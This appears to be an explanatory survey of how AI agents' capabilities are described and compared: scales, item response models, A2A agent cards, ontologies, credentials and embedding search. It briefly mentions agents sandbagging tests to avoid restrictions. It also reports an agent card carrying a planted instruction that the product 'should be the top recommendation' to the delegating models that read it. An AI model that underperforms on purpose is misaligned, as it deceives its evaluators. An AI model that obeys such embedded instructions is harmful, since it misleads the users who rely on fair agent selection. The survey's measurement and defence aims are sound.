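# Representing the capabilities of different AI agents on a common scale: ontologies, embeddings and measured profiles

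## What it means to put different AI agents on one scale

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model works towards a goal by repeatedly assessing the situation, acting and checking the result. Some agents write software, some operate office programs and some control robots. Putting their capabilities on a common scale means describing what each can do in a form that lets a person or a program compare them. The description may be a file that the provider publishes, an entry in a formal vocabulary, a place in a list of tasks, a set of estimated abilities, or a string of numbers learned from text or test results. Comparison is difficult whatever form the description takes, because agents differ in the model they run on, the software around it and the medium they work in, and a test that suits one agent may be impossible for another even to begin.

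Three invented agents can serve as examples. A coding agent receives a bug report and a folder of source code, reads and edits the files, and runs the tests. An office agent files expense claims. It looks at screenshots, moves a mouse and types, as a clerk would, because the accounts program can only be used through its graphical interface. A warehouse robot moves goods from shelves into crates. It runs on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and returns motor commands.

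Success means something different for each agent. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent typically passes if its change fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. For an agent that works on a screen, the tester checks that an order exists, for instance in a database, because reaching the confirmation page isn't enough. For the robot, someone has to look in the crate. Suppose the coding agent passes 70% of its tests, the office agent 60% and the robot 90%. These pass rates don't show which agent is the most capable, since a shift of easy crates could explain the robot's lead.

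### Who compares agents, and what they need to know

A firm buying an agent for a particular job needs to know how often the agent will do that job and at what price. An average success rate can mislead. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. A firm whose customers expect the same service every day should care more about the 42% figure.

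Software that delegates tasks has to choose an agent for each one without human supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the features of a task that affect this choice, including its cost, how hard the result is to verify and whether the effects can be undone. A program that delegates expense claims to an office agent therefore needs more than a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent can operate the accounts software. It also needs a fair estimate of its own ability, because it could do the job itself.

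Evaluators want findings that other laboratories can reproduce and build on. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that if one group calls a system more robust based on its own metric, nobody can systematically compare the result with other studies. Regulators have thresholds to apply. According to the European Commission, the autonomy and tool use of an agent's underlying model can be decisive in designating it a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties under the EU's AI Act.

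These needs differ. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing one of five coding agents, but not for a regulator, because the ranked agents could all fall below the regulator's threshold or all be well above it.

### Model, scaffold and agent

A model on its own takes a context (text, images or video) and returns an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this as the function y = LM(c). The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software that turns the model into an agent. It controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where notes and intermediate results go, what happens after an error and when the work stops. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs and grades tests.

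*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent precisely as a pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h, where the harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T. In the coding agent, C puts together the instructions, the tool descriptions and the part of the history that the model will see. The model replies, say with a request to open a file. U carries out the request, checks the output and updates the state. T determines whether the loop runs again. When the loop ends, a scoring rule gives the whole record of the run a score between 0 and 1.

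An agent's score belongs to the model and its scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded) scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. By comparison, the paper says that researchers present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful advances. It concludes that such a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. This seems right as a rule for reporting, but it leaves open how much of the 55.4% the model would keep in a different scaffold, which a buyer who plans to build one will want to know.

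### Capability, performance, propensity and permission

An agent's performance is its score on a particular set of tasks, while its capability is what it can do under stated conditions. Many conditions need to be stated. When *MedicalHarness* swaps scaffolds, for example, it holds fixed the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model's average score would change but its estimated ability would not. Zhou and colleagues took nearly 3,800 questions that mainly test knowledge of natural science and rated how much knowledge each demands, on levels from 0 to 5 and above. The language model Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly. If the 699 hardest questions had been repeated 500 times, its average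 would have dropped below 40%, but its ability, defined as the demand level at which it has an even chance of success, would have stayed at 4.3. This stability depends on the ratings being right, and a new batch of questions that were harder for some unrated reason would change the ability estimate too.

Failing a test is weak evidence that an agent lacks a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point when it distinguishes having a competence from displaying it successfully. Anthropic gives an example from τ2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, so it failed the test as written.

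Propensity is what an agent tends to do when several behaviours are open to it. More capability never hurts, but too much or too little of a propensity can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance and an overcautious one chooses the certain $10. Both give up expected value, even though they may be able to do the arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities such as offensive hacking and propensities such as lawlessness as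 different sources of risk, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

Permission is what the operator allows an agent to do. The office agent may be able to pay a claim while its account only lets it draft the payment. Tomašev and colleagues treat the transfer of authority as a separate part of delegation, and want tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. An operator can change permissions overnight without changing the agent. However, a log of finished jobs may not show whether an agent lacked permission or capability.

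### Kinds of scale

Numbers assigned to agents do not all support the same arithmetic. Perrier applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's standard classification of scales to AI. It sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Kind of scale | Example | Comparison it permits | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (nominal) | Works in text, on a screen or in the physical world | Same or different | Any one-to-one renaming |
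| Ordered levels (ordinal) | Rank on a leaderboard | Higher or lower | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Ability estimate with an arbitrary zero | Size of a difference; averages | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant |
| Ratio | Energy used, training time | "Twice as much" | Multiply by a positive constant |

Percentages cause the most trouble. An agent that scores 80% completed twice as many of the tasks as one that scores 40%, but as measures of capability these scores are at best ordinal, because going from 40% to 80% might take a small improvement on one set of tasks and an enormous one on another. Averaging ordered levels is no safer, since an agent at levels 1 and 5 on two skills has a mean of 3 only if the steps between levels are equal.

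The claim that an ability scale is a ratio scale can be tested. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains the test using temperature. Readings in kelvin and rankine are proportional, while Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ by an offset. Similarly, if an ability scale has a true zero, measuring the same systems against two different reference machines should give proportional numbers, which fall on a line through zero when plotted against each other. A high correlation is not enough to show this, because correlation ignores an offset.

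There may also be no single scale. Even an ordinal scale requires that, of any two agents, one is at least as capable as the other, and that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. The coding agent beats the robot at logic but loses to it at lifting boxes, so there may be no overall ranking of the two. Perrier counts such incomplete orderings among the main obstacles and suggests using partial or multi-dimensional orderings instead. An ability profile, with one number for each of several abilities, gives such an ordering.

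### Scores relative to other systems, and scores against a criterion

A percentile depends on which other systems are in the pool. If the coding agent beats 90% of its competitors in January and 60% in December, the agent itself may not have changed at all. For this reason, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call a population of AI models a very volatile reference point. Statistical methods that estimate abilities from many systems at once have the same problem, because adding new systems can alter the results for the old ones.

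A criterion-referenced score describes performance on the task itself, such as how many two-digit numbers the test taker can hold in memory or which level of a written rubric it reaches. The score does not change when other agents are tested. But criteria from different domains do not share a unit, so nobody can say how many remembered numbers equal one level of self-monitoring. Romero and colleagues propose humanity as the common reference. They give a task the level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and B is a base that they fit to data. With a base of 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do has level 2.

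This puts memory and self-monitoring on one scale, but the conversion is an estimate. Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so a language model extrapolates p from the results of existing tests, such as the PISA school assessments. The scale also excludes every item that needs visual material, so it suits the coding agent but is of little use so far for the office agent or the robot.

### The basic item response model

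Many of the statistical methods start from one formula, which psychologists developed for human test takers:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them, ability minus difficulty. An agent of ability 1 attempting a task of difficulty 0 has a gap of 1, so its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. On a task of difficulty 1 its chance is 50%, and on one of difficulty 2 it is about 27%. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, so a gap of 1 logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

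Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in an item response model changes none of its predictions. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and an agent of ability 2 is not twice as able as one of ability 1. Psychometricians disagree about whether even the differences between abilities are meaningful. Zhou and colleagues recount that some defend statements about odds as meaningful, while others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the abilities yields an equally valid model, in which case the scale only ranks the agents.

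A common extension multiplies the gap by a discrimination parameter, so that success depends more sharply on ability for some tasks than for others. An ability estimate then depends on which items a model gets wrong as well as on how many, so equally accurate models may end up with unequal estimates, as Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper that asks evaluators to state their theory of capability. Under the basic formula, two agents that attempt the same tasks and succeed on the same number always receive the same estimate. The two versions reflect different ideas of what it means to be capable, and neither is the correct one.

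Propensities need a different curve from capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build it by multiplying two logistic functions, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit. Without the upper limit, the model reduces to the ordinary capability model.

All these formulas treat any variation that ability and difficulty don't explain as chance, which is doubtful for AI systems. Jo and Wilson point to evidence that changing a question's wording, the sampling settings or the surrounding context shifts results systematically. An estimate from one phrasing and one set-up may therefore be biased in a way that adding more questions of the same kind will not average out.

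### Requirements for a common representation

What buyers, delegating software, evaluators and regulators have to do with a description of an agent yields six requirements.

1. Coverage. The representation needs a place for the coding agent, the office agent and the robot. The first rubrics of Zhou and colleagues deal with tasks in text only.
2. Comparability. The same entry has to mean the same thing for two agents, including the conditions behind it: scaffold, number of attempts, time and money allowed.
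3. Prediction of new tasks. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and that figure gives no informed estimate for one particular problem, even one known to be very easy.
4. Interpretability. A reader should be able to trace an expected failure to its cause, for instance a task that demands level 4 of an ability in which the agent has level 2. Whether the label on that ability is accurate is a separate matter, which psychologists call construct validity.
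5. Cost. Rating 16,108 text tasks on 18 dimensions took 289,944 annotations, which only a language model could supply cheaply. Robot trials need a machine, a floor and somebody to refill the shelves.
6. Resistance to misreporting. A provider who writes the description has a reason to flatter the product. An agent can also perform below its capabilities in a test, possibly to avoid restrictions, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging. A buyer or regulator needs some way to check the entry without relying on either of them.

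## Published capability descriptions: agent cards and formal ontologies

The simplest description of an agent is one its provider writes and publishes. It takes little effort to produce and works for coding agents, office agents and warehouse robots alike, because the provider can mention whatever matters for each. Making these descriptions comparable is harder. Formats such as the agent card fix the fields, so the same kind of information is always in the same place. Formal ontologies define the terms and their relations, so software can infer, for example, that an agent for expense claims should also suit a travel claim.

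### The Agent2Agent card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. A provider describes its agent in a JSON file called an agent card and publishes the card at a fixed path on its own domain. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a delegating program downloads the card, places its free text in a language model's context and decides whether to call the agent, all without human review.

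The card in version 1.0 has 14 fields, eight of them required. The provider of the office agent might fill them in like this:

| Field | Possible entry | Form |
|---|---|---|
| name (required) | Expense Assistant | Free text |
| description (required) | Files employees' expense claims | Free text |
| version (required) | 1.2.0 | Text of the provider's choice |
| supportedInterfaces (required) | Web address, protocol binding, A2A version | Structured |
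| capabilities (required) | Streaming: no; push notifications: yes | Yes-or-no flags, plus extensions |
| defaultInputModes (required) | application/pdf, text/plain | Media types |
| defaultOutputModes (required) | application/json | Media types |
| skills (required) | File an expense claim | Mostly free text |
| provider | Company name and website | Free text and web address |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | Login method | Structured |
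| signatures | The provider's digital signature | Cryptographic |
| documentationUrl, iconUrl | Links to a manual and a logo | Web addresses |

Media types are standard labels for data formats, so a program can compare them without interpreting prose. It can compare the flags and login methods the same way. Despite its broad name, the "capabilities" field records whether the agent supports protocol features such as streaming its answers, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0.

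An agent card describes what the agent can do in its description and its list of skills. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and a set of tags, while example requests and media types are optional. Providers choose their own tags, so one may write "expenses" and another "reimbursement" for the same job.

Google Cloud describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". The card has no field for the success rate, the tasks it was measured on or the number of attempts. A provider can put a figure in the description, but the format doesn't tie it to any test. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a card for a cryptocurrency agent that advertised 94.7% accuracy in its description and also contained the instruction that the product "should be the top recommendation".

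The card also doesn't show the medium in which an agent works. Input and output modes cover only what passes between the agent and its client. The office agent takes in a PDF and returns a confirmation, so its card could match the card of an agent that files claims through a programming interface, although only the office agent can fail because a button has moved. A card for the warehouse robot might list plain text as both input and output. The weight it can lift would have to go into the free text or into an extension, an optional block whose content the protocol doesn't specify.

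### How many cards follow the specification

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated page in the directory APIs.io, counts 421 providers that serve an agent card. Of these, 258 (61%) pass all the page's structural checks. Another 124 fail a serious check, for example by giving "capabilities" as a list where the specification requires an object, and 36 still use an address that is no longer part of the protocol.

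The 61% figure is uncertain because the checks seem to mix versions of the protocol. APIs.io counts the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error and expects every card to declare a "protocolVersion". In Google Cloud's reference for version 1.0, "supportedInterfaces" is a required field and contains the protocol version. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, this field replaced a single web address in version 1.0. A card that follows version 1.0 could therefore fail, while many of the cards that APIs.io passes declare version 0.3. Checking against version 1.0 alone might give a higher or lower figure.

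Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, meaning cards with all eight required fields. Two annotators read these cards for signs of manipulation and, after discussing their disagreements, labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text and did not run the agents, so neither the number of valid cards nor the number labelled benign indicates how many agents can do what their cards claim.

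### Catalogue entries and directory records

An agent card is useful only to a program that can find it. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard for finding agents and tools. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* dates the first draft, version 0.9, to 28 May 2026. Google published *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* in June, and the *ARD Specification* reached version 0.91 on 26 August. Under ARD, a provider publishes a catalogue on its own domain, search services index many such catalogues, and a client queries a search service for agents or tools that could help with a task.

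ARD takes its entry format from a separate draft, *AI Catalog*. An entry must have an identifier, a display name, a media type that shows what kind of resource it is, and either a link to the full description or the description itself. A text summary, tags, a version, a date, a publisher and security information are optional. ARD adds two to five sample requests. In an example from AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026), the entry for a weather agent lists the capabilities "WeatherTool" and "ForecastTool" and the sample request "5-day forecast for Seattle". A provider might give the office agent the sample request "file the hotel receipt from my trip to Leeds".

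The media type separates agents from datasets and tools, but providers again describe what their agents do in their own words. A search gives each result a semantic relevance score from 0 to 100. The score measures how well the entry matches the wording of the request, so it is not a common scale of capability. API Evangelist notes that the specification also forbids reading it as a rating of safety or trust. Few domains publish a catalogue so far. API Evangelist probed 43,834 and found nine that do, none of them fully conformant.

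The Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) controls the vocabulary much more tightly. It comes from AGNTCY, a project in which Cisco plays a large part. As AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* explains, a provider describes an agent in a record and annotates the record with skills and domains. Modules can add further information. The skills come from a taxonomy that gives each one a number and a path, so two records with skill 10202 both refer to summarisation. According to AGNTCY's *Records and Validation*, a directory that validates records against the schema rejects any skill that the schema does not define.

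The same page gives a sample record for an email agent, which shows how a fixed vocabulary can leave out a capability. The description is "An agent that can send and receive emails", but the record's three skills are search, summarisation and document retrieval, none of which covers sending a message. A program that reads only the controlled terms would miss the agent's ability to act on somebody's behalf.

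The fixed vocabulary allows exact filtering. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a query for agents that write summaries in their own words, work in healthcare, stream their output and have passed a particular safety evaluation. The directory keeps a list of records for each term and returns the records that appear on all four lists. A record can have test results as separate attachments, but providers don't have to supply them, and ranking agents by their scores is still future work.

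| Format | Controlled terms | Free text | Where a test result could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card | Media types, protocol flags, login methods | Descriptions, skill names, tags, examples | An extension |
| ARD entry | Media type of the resource | Summary, tags, capabilities, sample requests | A document linked from the security information |
| OASF record | Skills and domains | Name, description | A module or an attachment |

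All three formats leave the last column optional.

### Ontologies for web services

An ontology defines classes of things and the relations between them in a logical language, so that a program can draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. If hotel receipts are a kind of receipt, and an agent accepts receipts, the program can conclude that the agent accepts hotel receipts.

Computer scientists applied this idea to software services long before language models. LARKS, a language developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1990s, gave advertisements and requests the same structure so a matchmaking program could compare them slot by slot. Two larger frameworks, OWL-S and WSMO, followed in the 2000s. *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (Payne, Tamma and Daga, 2026) revisits both for today's agents. An OWL-S description has three parts: a profile of what the service does, a process model of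 how it works and a grounding that explains how to call it. In these terms, an A2A card has a prose profile and a grounding, but no process model.

The OWL-S profile describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. The office agent's profile could read:

- Inputs: a receipt and an employee number.
- Output: an expense claim.
- Precondition: the employee has an account in the accounts program.
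- Effect: the claim is waiting for a manager's approval.

Inputs and outputs are information that passes between client and service, whereas preconditions and effects are facts about the world before and after the service runs. A description needs both. For example, the warehouse robot may output only the message "done", while its effect is that the goods have moved from the shelf to the crate. A2A cards have media types for inputs and outputs, but no field for preconditions or effects.

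WSMO's main addition was the mediator, a component that translates between two vocabularies. Developers described mediators in the same formal terms as services, so that a program could search for one when a service used unfamiliar vocabulary. Payne and colleagues argue that a mediator's description should also include its inputs and outputs, so that a program can check whether the translation will cover the task before calling a service.

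### A match for the office agent

Suppose a delegating program holds a hotel receipt and an employee number. It wants a travel claim that is waiting for approval. The shared ontology contains the classes rail claim, travel claim and expense claim, each a special case of the next, and defines a hotel receipt as a kind of receipt. A widely used scheme, which Paolucci and colleagues published in 2002, sorts the possible matches into four grades:

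| Output that an agent advertises | Relation to the requested travel claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Travel claim | Same class | Exact |
| Expense claim | More general class | Usable if the provider covers every kind of expense claim |
| Rail claim | More specific class | Partial: covers only some travel claims |
| Purchase order | Neither contains the other | Failure |

The office agent advertises expense claims, so its output matches as a more general class. The test is reversed for inputs, because the agent has to accept what the client has. The agent requires a receipt, and a hotel receipt is a kind of receipt, so the input fits. An agent that accepted only rail receipts would fail this test. The program then checks the precondition by looking up whether the employee has an account. Finally, it compares effects, which match because the agent leaves the claim waiting for approval, as requested.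 If the request had been for a paid claim, the match would have failed, because the operator lets this agent draft payments but not make them.

A keyword comparison could not reach this conclusion, because the words "hotel" and "travel" don't appear in the agent's profile. But the conclusion still relies on trusting the provider's description in two ways. The grade for a more general class depends on the assumption that an agent for expense claims handles all of them, including a hotel bill in two currencies. The grade is also the same whether the agent succeeds on 60% of claims or 95%.

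Payne and colleagues add that a description alone cannot establish how useful a resource is, because that also depends on who is asking. They distinguish a signifier, a property that a publisher declares, from an affordance, which is what a resource lets a particular agent do for a particular task. For example, a medical database may be highly useful to an agent that shares its clinical vocabulary but useless to a legal agent with no mapping to it. Their proposed profile covers four things: which inferences the database's schema supports, whether it defines the client's terms, how far the client can rely on the answers (an empty answer may mean that something is false or only that nobody recorded it), and how much of this a client can find out before sending a query. The profile applies to knowledge graphs, a type of database, and extending it to agents that call other agents is future work.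 The equivalent for the office agent would be a description that a program evaluates afresh for each client and task.

### Current ontologies for agents and robots

*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies formal matching to current protocols. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It dates from April 2026 and was due to expire on 23 October unless renewed. The draft requires six classes: agent, capability, intent, task, context and semantic profile. These record which capabilities a task requires and which an agent has, so a program can compare them. The semantic profile travels with a message and identifies the ontology and version that define its terms. In the draft's example, a translation request contains the abbreviation "LLM", which could mean Master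 of Laws in another field, and the profile specifies that it means large language model.

Before a task starts, the two agents check whether their vocabularies are compatible. If both use the same ontology in compatible versions, they have a direct match. If they use different ontologies but a mapping between them exists, they have a mapped match. Otherwise the agent rejects the request or falls back on another method. A mapping file names the source and target ontologies and contains the mapping rules and a confidence value. The draft recommends creating the mapping by comparing the labels of two terms, their positions in their hierarchies, and the inputs, outputs and past success of the capabilities. Of these, only past success concerns performance, and the draft lists no field for it in the mapping file.

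One of the draft's examples maps a request for "radiology-report-summary" to an agent that offers "clinical-note-summarize", with a confidence of 0.91. That number refers to how well the two terms match, not to the share of radiology reports the agent will summarise correctly.

Community groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publish proposals that are not standards. *Agent Ontology Alignment* (Di Maio, 2026) maps one agent vocabulary, IDL, to another, HMAS, which describes systems of people, machines and agents. The mapping treats "agent" as the same class in both. It makes IDL's "capability" a subclass of HMAS's "ability", so every capability is an ability, but not necessarily the reverse. It also declares the relations "has capability" and "has ability" equivalent.

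Together, these last two statements may erase the distinction that the subclass was meant to preserve. Ontologies usually specify what a relation can point to, and "has capability" would naturally point only to capabilities. If IDL does this, then anything an agent has as an ability it also has as a capability, so a reasoning program will classify every ability that an agent actually has as a capability. An automatic consistency check would not detect the problem, because no contradiction arises. Di Maio asks reviewers of the draft to look for incorrect subclass relations, and this combination deserves their attention.

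A proposal posted to a W3C mailing list in February 2026, *Using the Agent Ontology with Schema.org for App and SaaS Developers*, separates what an agent offers from how it does the work. A capability is a phrase for human readers, such as "Find and book flights", and a skill is the identifier of the operation behind it. This lets a provider change its software without changing what it advertises. But the skill in this example is described only as searching for flights, and the vocabulary has no rule that would detect that the booking step is missing.

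Robots have had ontologies for longer, but these cover capability in little detail. *Towards a Modular Ontology for Autonomous Robotic Orchestration*, by McCain, Jaldi and colleagues, examines two well-known frameworks, OCRA and KnowRob. OCRA's developers used it to let a robotic arm share a task safely with a person, and KnowRob combines an ontology with simulation and a memory of past episodes. Both import a capability class from a third ontology, SOMA, which leaves the class entirely abstract, and McCain and colleagues find that neither framework makes meaningful use of it. They are developing a more detailed version for software that assigns robots to tasks, drawing on a dataset that divides basic robot skills into gripper skills and motion skills. A particular set of capabilities gives a robot an "archetype", such as explorer, and each task description includes the archetype required.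 The warehouse robot would qualify for a picking task because it has a gripper and can move between shelves. The work is at an early stage and does not yet include the logical rules that would enforce the archetypes.

### Detail, rival vocabularies and upkeep

Anyone designing a vocabulary has to choose how specific its terms are. If the most specific term is "office work", the office agent and a program that formats slides look identical, but if every accounts program has its own term, hardly any two agents share one. Muscariello and colleagues aim for at most four levels in the skill taxonomy and rejected designs with more than six, which leave many branches nearly empty and force broad queries to merge long lists. A2A doesn't specify how detailed skills should be. The providers in the APIs.io directory publish 2,667 skills, about six each on average, but one company-data service lists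 116. That number reflects how the provider divided up its service, so counting skills is a poor way to compare agents.

Conflicting vocabularies are a larger obstacle, and even basic words differ in meaning. "Capabilities" are protocol features in an A2A card and functions of an agent in the IETF draft. "Skill" means an ability in A2A, an optional refinement of a capability in the IETF draft and an executable operation in the Agent Ontology. Incompatibility can arise even within one framework. AGNTCY lets an organisation add terms to the official OASF taxonomy. The organisation can still receive official records, but directories that use the official taxonomy can't receive its records. An organisation that changes or removes official terms can exchange records only with others that made exactly the same changes.

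Mappings are the usual solution and they help, but each one can introduce errors. If two mappings are each right with probability 0.9 and their errors are independent, a chain of both is right with probability 0.81. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, recommends keeping the provider's original text next to the standardised tags so that a reviewer can see what the conversion changed. It also warns that a match in meaning does not prove that an agent has the capability. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) shows that an A2A agent can also clear up an ambiguous request by asking what the client meant, but this happens only after the client has chosen an agent.

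Someone also has to maintain a shared capability vocabulary, and *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) calls it an open question who should do this and how the vocabulary should change. AGNTCY's design lets several authorities publish their own branches. Each skill definition has a version number whose first part changes only when the meaning changes in an incompatible way, so a program can detect that two records rely on different definitions. Versioning doesn't update the records, however, and a record can go out of date even if its definitions stay the same.

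Language models can take over much of the writing. In the method from *Toward a Method to Generate Capability Ontologies from Natural Language Descriptions* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues, 2024), a person describes a capability in ordinary language, and a model uses a few examples to turn the description into a formal ontology. Software then checks the syntax and looks for contradictions and for invented or missing elements. The model corrects the errors, and a person reviews the result. Logical reasoning can catch, for example, an object that belongs to two mutually exclusive classes (*On the Use of Large Language Models to Generate Capability Ontologies*, 2024). Formal descriptions therefore take much less work than they did for the developers of OWL-S. But the checks compare the ontology with its own rules and with the original text, so it can pass all of them even if the provider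 wrote that the warehouse robot lifts 50 kg when it lifts only 15.

Finally, most of these vocabularies record only whether an agent has a skill. AGNTCY's marker for a passed safety evaluation is based on a measurement, but it shows only that the agent passed. With a pass mark of 90%, agents that score 91% and 99% would receive the same marker. Ontologies can also hold numbers, so a provider could state that the office agent files 60% of claims correctly. But none of these vocabularies specifies the test conditions that would make this figure comparable with another provider's.

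### What a signed credential proves

A provider can sign its description by using a private key to compute a code, the signature, from the exact text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. A2A cards have an optional field for signatures. In AGNTCY's directory, a record's name is an unverified label. A record that lists Cisco as its owner, for example, counts as verified only if the signature on its ownership claim can be verified with a key that Cisco publishes on its own domain.

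A signature therefore shows who made a claim, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive statements about what an agent can do. If the office agent's provider signs the sentence "handles all expense claims", a client can later hold the provider to it. That gives an honest provider a reason to be careful, but it doesn't improve the agent's handling of hotel bills.

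Even the proof of authorship depends on what is signed and how the client checks it. In the AI Catalog draft, the signature covers a block of security information called the trust manifest. The entry's summary is outside that block, so someone could rewrite the summary without invalidating the signature. The linked agent card is protected only if the manifest includes a digest, a short code computed from the card's content, and the client checks the downloaded card against that digest. The client also needs a trustworthy source for the public key. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that the check is circular if anyone who can alter the catalogue can also alter the page that holds the key.

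Several designs add credentials from outside parties. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes AgentFacts, a format that adds a section on certification and trust to fields from the A2A card. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), a registry publishes "trust cards" with certificate fingerprints, references to a public log, the agent's current status and a trust level. A search service then filters out agents whose registration has expired or whose status is revoked. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* proposes tokens that attest to particular capabilities. Such credentials can be better evidence than a provider's own word if the issuer has tested the agent and has no stake in the result.

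Suppose an independent laboratory signs a statement that version 1.2.0 of the office agent filed 36 of 60 test claims correctly. The signature proves that the laboratory made it. A buyer still has to find out how the laboratory chose the 60 claims, which accounts program the agent used, and whether the agent now answering at the address on the card is the one the laboratory tested.

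## Turning agent descriptions into embeddings for search

A controlled vocabulary works only if providers and clients use the same terms or somebody has mapped one set of terms to the other. Embeddings remove this requirement. A language model turns each agent's description and the task into vectors, or lists of numbers, that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. A program then finds the agents nearest to the task. "Reimbursement" can match "expense claim" even if no ontology connects them. But the distance between two vectors reflects how similar the texts are, so a buyer cannot use it to judge how well an agent works.

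### From a profile to a ranked list

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, describe how to build such a search. In its usual form it has five steps:

1. The agent fills in a structured profile with its skills and tools, its role (such as planner or translator) and its current limits, such as memory and workload.
2. Software writes the profile out as ordinary text.
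3. An encoder, a language model that returns a vector instead of words, converts the text into several hundred numbers.
4. An index stores the vector.
5. When a task arrives, the same encoder converts its description into a vector, and the program ranks the agents by their similarity to it.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

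The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers and gave the task "file this hotel receipt" the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. The agents' vectors below are invented too, and each has length 5.

| Agent | Vector | Numerator | Cosine similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
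| Office agent | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Coding agent | (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Warehouse robot | (−4, 3) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

The office agent ranks first. Its score of 0.96 measures how similar its description is to the query, not how likely it is to succeed. An agent that files claims badly could have the same vector if its provider described it in the same words.

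Comparing a task with every stored vector takes too long in a very large registry. HNSW, a common index, links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the task and examines only a small part of the collection, so it sometimes misses the nearest agent. Guo and colleagues instead compress each vector into a short code and train a model to produce the codes of suitable agents directly from the task.

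In their simulation with 4,000 agents, this trained system ranked the right agent first 58% of the time, compared with 35% for BM25, a standard word-matching method, and 36% for an ordinary embedding search. Embeddings alone were therefore barely better than word matching here, and the improvement came from the parts that Guo and colleagues added.

Word matching also produces scores that people can check, because they can see which words contributed to the total. *SSR* (Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca, 2026) scores an agent card by adding up the words and two-word phrases it shares with the task, giving rare ones more weight. Among 1,000 cards, a word that appears on nine of them adds about 5.6 to the score, while a word on every card adds 1. No number in an embedding stands for a named skill, so a cosine of 0.96 has no comparable explanation. However, the request "reimburse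 a hotel bill" has no useful word in common with "files employees' expense claims", so word matching would not find the office agent.

Either method can produce a shortlist for a language model to choose from. In tests by Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues, giving the model at most ten cards instead of all 1,000 cut its input by 98.8%.

### Versioned Capability Vectors

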